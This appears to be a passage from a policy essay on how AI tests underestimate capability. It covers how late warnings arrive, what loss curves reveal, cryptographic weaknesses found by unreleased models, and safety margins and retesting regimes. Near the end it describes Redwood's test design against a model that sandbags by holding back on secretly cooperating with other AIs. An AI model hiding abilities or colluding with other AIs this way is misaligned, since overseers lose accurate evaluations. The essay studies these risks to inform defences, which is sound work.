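Warnings can also reach the public late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this assessment nearly four months after 15 July.

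Faster progress makes any delay in copying a method matter more. If competitors need four months to copy it and the leader is improving twice as fast as before, the leader gains as much in those four months as it used to gain in eight. The gap in ability therefore doubles, unless the competitors have sped up too.

Outsiders can tell that the acceleration involved new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The acceleration therefore didn't come from someone suddenly finding much more ability in an unchanged model. But the public version doesn't show how much of the gain came from better base models rather than reinforcement learning. Alfour's suspicion that companies know things outsiders don't is clearly right here, though much of what Anthropic concealed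 was about how to build better models.

### What a loss curve can separate

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, gives outsiders a way to separate some of these causes. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reported them as log-perplexity:

*log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)*

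Lower scores are better. A score of 0.904 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%. Prompting, scaffolds and later reinforcement learning don't change the base model's score. If a company's models improve while this score stays the same, the gain must have come after pretraining.

Kaplan compared these losses with Anthropic's capability index. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

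| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a better base model. Claude gained 10 points, from 130 to 140, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also at nearly constant loss. The jump to reasoning models therefore did come from later training and longer thinking, as many outsiders had assumed, but they had to wait more than two years after o1's announcement for the numbers.

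Even with those numbers, nobody can tell from the loss whether later training drew out an old ability or built a new one. A fall in loss is also hard to interpret when other things change. OpenAI had been giving its models open maths problems for more than a year before it upgraded to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 and groundbreaking results began to appear. The stronger base model is a natural explanation, since the problems weren't new, but thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the correlation doesn't show how much the lower loss contributed, because OpenAI was improving everything else as well.

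Companies use different test texts and tokenizers, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI may even have changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact.

Microsoft avoided the first problem by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own test set, with the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had by then reached about 0.76, so it still led in pretraining, but the comparison doesn't show whether the lead came from better methods, better data or more computation.

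Anthropic's current private lead also seems to include stronger base models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on the capability index. Better elicitation after pretraining could explain some of the higher score but none of the lower loss.

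### A discovery with the method withheld

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government promptly, but did not publicly name the affected algorithms or describe their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

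The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so in principle anyone could have found them. Two companies did so within months of each other, which suggests that the discovery didn't depend on a trick known to only one of them, although it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. Others may follow, and the companies warn that not all research labs are American. They now plan to replace their own vulnerable systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

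Their announcement could also speed up rediscovery. Before it, researchers risked spending months on a problem with no solution. Now they know that AI can find weaknesses in cryptography people still rely on, much as DeepSeek and Alibaba learned from o1's announcement that a certain kind of training worked. The hint is much less useful without the algorithms' names, but it still helps.

The mathematical attack and the way the companies got their models to find it are separate secrets. A person who knew the attack could use it without AI. Only the second secret could be an elicitation method, and outsiders have almost no evidence about it. Because the models were unreleased, a stronger model is the simplest explanation, but a better scaffold or a very large compute budget could have contributed. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, guesses that AI companies run their models with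 roughly 10,000 times as much computation as ordinary users.

To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to give a released model the same problem, scaffold and budget. If it also found the weaknesses, the ability was already available to anyone willing to pay for the search. For now, only the two companies and the governments they have briefed could set up that test.

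## What each view implies for warning time

Warning time is the time between the first recognised sign of a dangerous ability and its use by people who could do harm, or by the AI itself. If Alfour is right, testers recognise the sign late because the model already had the ability when they cleared it. If his critics are right, testers are only a little late, and most people who could do harm must wait for lower prices or better models. The testers' delay and this wait can both be expressed in months.

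### What a missed factor costs

Suppose time horizons double every *d* months and tests always show them *k* times too short. Testers will see models reach a dangerous task length only when the true horizon is already *k* times longer. Growing by a factor of *k* takes log₂(*k*) doublings, so:

*warning lost = d × log₂(k)*

In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget raised the time horizon sevenfold. With *k* = 7, the loss of warning time is about 13 months if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI measured at small budgets, and about 8 months if it doubles every 2.9 months, as AISI measured at large budgets.

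How late a warning comes depends on the level at which the alarm is set. The best models could do 14-hour tasks when the small-budget test showed 2 hours. On the steeper trend, they had passed 2 hours about 8 months earlier, so an alarm set at 2 hours on the small-budget test would go off about 8 months late. On the slower trend, that test would take another 13 months to show 14 hours, so an alarm set at 14 hours would go off 13 months late. If both trends continued, each further doubling of the alarm level would add nearly 2 months to the delay.

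Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a sevenfold gap means about 10 months less warning, though this estimate applies a software trend to a gap from hacking tasks. The table shows the months of warning lost for several gap sizes.

| Tests understate the horizon by a factor of | Doubling every 2.9 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
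|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 12.7 | 15.6 | 20.3 |

The LessWrong commenter who doubts that the overhang has grown guessed that very heavy spending would put a model 6 to 12 months ahead, which is a factor of 3 to 10 at METR's pace. So even a sceptic can expect ordinary tests to miss most of a year of progress. The two sides disagree about how many people could afford to use the extra capability.

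The formula assumes a steady doubling time and a constant gap. It also assumes that task length is a good guide to danger, which is more plausible for hacking than for help with biological weapons. It measures how long an ability was available before the tests showed it. If nobody used the better method in that time, the late warning did no harm.

METR's horizons also depend on estimates of how long people need for each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied those estimates and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's pace, that would shift the date of crossing a danger line by more than 4 months. The gap *k* is less affected because it compares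 two horizons on the same tasks, so much of the error cancels. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people did the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Progress may also be slower in ordinary work. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of task that agents inside OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in March, agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that by October they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The length of task they could complete about 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

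If the doubling time were seven months, a sevenfold gap would reduce warning time by nearly 20 months. Slower progress delays the danger, but ordinary tests also take longer to catch up with what models can already do.

### Waiting for the price to fall

On the gradual view, an expensive run can reveal an ability before most people can afford it. The notice this gives depends on how fast prices fall:

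*months of notice = 12 × log(price now ÷ affordable price) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)*

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in computation and a typical criminal would pay $100. If the price falls 73-fold a year, as Ruiloba Portilla estimates for one set of tests, there would be about 13 months of warning before it reaches $100. Ruiloba Portilla also cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Those rates would give about 25 months and 8 months of warning.

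The warning time starts only when someone pays for the expensive run and publishes the result. It also gives no protection against a government or rich criminal group that can pay $10,000 immediately instead of waiting for the price to fall. AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 on average, so hardly any of that wait was left by the time AISI measured them.

### Who gets the warning

A method that improves gradually in public gives everyone warning. Testers can try each new version, software makers can start looking for flaws, and governments can follow the results. Criminals can follow the results too, so the warning lasts only as long as they need to turn the method into a working attack, plus any time they wait for prices to fall. Testers also have to keep up with the method, and those who relied on low token limits had not.

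If a private elicitation method leaks, the public may learn of it only after attacks have begun. Suppose a company finds a much better scaffold in January, a thief copies it in June and criminals start using it in August, but outside testers work out what happened only in October. The company could have warned someone during the five months before the theft, but the public learned two months after the first attacks. If the scaffold had instead appeared openly on the internet in June, defenders would have had two months to prepare before the attacks, although they would have got it no earlier than the attackers.

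The leak is the most abrupt of these possibilities, because the method could improve every model it works on within days. The effect would be smaller if the method needed expensive training or worked on only one company's models.

If a company uses a method only on its own projects, outside criminals don't have it. The danger comes from insiders, from the AI itself, or from research that moves faster than the company's safeguards. Staff and any evaluators or officials the company lets in may notice, but everyone else depends on what those people can say.

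Insiders also see models run on budgets that few testers would use. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. $23,000 would pay for about 2,300 of AISI's hacking runs.

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal polls and interviews, and much of the gain presumably came from a better model. The public learned of the gain only because Anthropic had let METR investigate. Their agreement allowed METR to say when a conclusion depended on evidence Anthropic had removed, but not what that evidence was. The blogger thezvi wants Congress to demand the full report.

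Even an AI company may recognise a change in its own development late. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

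### Models that nobody can recall

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can respond to a dangerous new method by blocking it, lowering the token limit or taking the model offline. In its October filing, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warns investors that it may discover abilities only after deployment and have to withdraw or retrain models at significant expense.

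A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or make users install a safer version. Users have complete copies of the parameters and can run them on their own computers, even after the developer removes the download page. They can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The same is true of a stolen model, though fewer people may have copies of it.

A developer deciding whether to release open weights therefore has to allow for every method people might discover while the model is still useful. If a model's horizon is half the dangerous length at release and new scaffolds quadruple it over the next two years, the model will exceed that length even though its original test was accurate. Redwood Research thinks a developer probably cannot build a test that stands in for the entire machine-learning research community.

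Open weights make it easier to get warnings from old models, because anyone can retest them with a new elicitation method, whereas outsiders lose access to a closed model when its developer retires it. But these warnings can only help people prepare, since no one can recall the weights once they are released.

### Christiano's trade

Christiano put rough numbers on his argument that early work on agents uses up easy gains. He guessed that if such work brings AI progress forward by one day now, about half a day comes back later. He also guessed that a day of safety research when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now:

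*net effect = (days returned × value of a later day) − 1*

This gives 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so on his estimates the speed-up neither helps nor hurts.

He was sympathetic to any return from 0 to 0.9 days. Later days might also be worth more than twice as much as days now. He thought a day of work on government policy had already more than doubled in value over a few years, and he expected several more doublings. Two doublings would make a later day worth four of today's.

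| Days returned | Net effect if a later day is worth 2 | Net effect if a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The return on speeding up work in a field depends on how neglected the field is. Christiano reasoned that this return must average zero across all AI research, since bringing everything forward by a day makes everything happen a day sooner. Fields with little investment should return more than average because they can expand easily later, and fields with heavy investment should return less. Coding agents are no longer neglected, so speeding up work on them may now bring little or no return, in which case it would not be worth doing.

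The return could still be high in a neglected field where Alfour is right about the overhang. But Christiano was thinking mainly about AI taking control from people, and his calculation leaves out misuse. A published method for getting more help from AI with biological weapons could do harm no matter how many days it returned.

Publishing test results is a different choice from publishing methods. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about what models can do are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from any resulting acceleration of AI progress. One of his reasons was that the people advancing AI fastest already have a good idea of what models can do.

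### Safety margins and training limits

A company can allow for an elicitation gap by acting before its tests reach the danger line. If it acts when the measured horizon is still *m* times too short to be dangerous:

*notice before the danger line = d × log₂(m ÷ k)*

At METR's pace, if tests underestimate ability by a factor of 7, a company with a fourfold margin acts almost 3 months too late. A sixteenfold margin gives it about 4 months of notice. But researchers can measure only a gap's minimum size, so nobody can be sure that a margin is big enough. On Alfour's view, companies would need very large margins, which would impose burdensome safeguards on many models that turn out to be harmless.

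Another approach is to limit training, so that safety depends less on test scores. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement to do this. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, the agreement would require developers to get approval for training runs above 10²² operations and would ban runs above 10²⁴. It would also limit post-training to 10²³ operations.

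This works only if people cannot get far past the limit by other means. Toby Ord worries that extra inference computation could make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 10²⁷. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate of about 25 times more inference for each tenfold increase in training, that would take about 16,000 times more inference. Scores would probably stop rising before then. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the limits remain useful but should allow for some jump from inference.

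Fine-tuning is harder to detect. Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, a thousandth of the level at which developers would need approval. Developers could also run a model for longer to write better training data for a new model of the same size. Ruiloba Portilla finds this harder to dismiss than Ord's worry about run-time computation, although there is no direct evidence of how much companies have done this.

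### Testing again

Deployed models can become more dangerous as people find better elicitation methods, so Redwood suggests repeating the tests whenever scaffolds or post-training improve. If methods for a deployed model added nearly six months of progress a year, as Anthropic informally estimates for post-training, tests every six months could miss up to three months of progress. A sudden gain could come the day after a test, so there is reason to retest when a new method appears as well as on fixed dates.

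A safety test also has to show the most a model could do, but an ordinary score is usually only a lower bound. For misuse by people, Redwood requires the testers to be more capable than the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might use a model. The contractors can also use any better scaffold that someone publishes, but they could still miss a private method or underestimate a government with more staff.

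Redwood has separate conditions for a model that might hold back. The developer first lists the reasons it might do so, such as reluctance to cause harm or a habit of imitating people. Training a version of the model to help with every request should remove most of these reasons. The developer then has to argue that any remaining reason is unlikely. The evidence could include the model's inability to think of a strategy for hiding its abilities, or scores that follow the usual trend, although many abilities have no reliable trend.

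If that argument fails, the developer can fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. This works only if the model also holds back during training and the training stops it from doing so. Redwood gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on secretly cooperating with other AIs, and that task is in the test set, the training never corrects this and the model looks safe in the test.

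### Several budgets and early forecasts

Testers can also report a curve of performance against computation instead of a single score, as the AI researcher Noam Brown proposed in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk. He also wants companies' safety policies to account for realistic use with large amounts of computation.

AISI now tests models at several compute budgets. It is trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. It is also working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. At the highest price AISI has paid, five runs of a billion tokens on each of its 107 hacking tasks would cost about $640,000. A government could pay that for a few important models, but few outside researchers could.

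This tool works well for the kind of gap AISI found, but only if the testers' scaffold can use the extra tokens.

Fine-tuning can also be used to forecast abilities that models do not yet show. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measured how the model strength needed for the ability changed with the amount of fine-tuning data, then used that trend to estimate the strength needed without fine-tuning. On standard language tests, they could sometimes predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times more computation. If effective training computation grows tenfold a year, that gives about 7 months' warning. The method predicts what better base models will do, so it could still miss abilities that come from a new scaffold.

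The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines several of these tools. Companies that sign it agree to elicit abilities at least as well as the people who might realistically misuse their models. They also agree to keep a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test, but they still have to judge how large either could be. For their most capable models, they must update their risk reports at least every six months, with some exceptions. At METR's pace, six months is 1.7 doublings, enough for horizons to triple.

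### Acting on expected progress

These tools help the public less when a company keeps its best models to itself. OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to publish signs that AI is speeding up their own research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration. Zinner explains that Anthropic can meet it by making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

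The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling. On 10 November 2026, the company told investors that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

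A benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. If that evidence lags by six months, a company that waits for it acts six months late, but the company can avoid the delay by acting on a correct six-month forecast. Anthropic's August risk report shows how small the margin can be. The company put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

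However, outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who did not read the share-sale documents could easily have missed the decision.

Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for threats from staff and other AI systems. It also plans stronger security, more tests of its models' behaviour and risk reports with outside review. Its policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

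Faster research would also shrink the safety margins for other dangers. If horizons double every 4.7 months, acting two doublings early gives about 9 months of notice, before subtracting any elicitation gap. That notice would fall to less than 5 months if progress became twice as fast.
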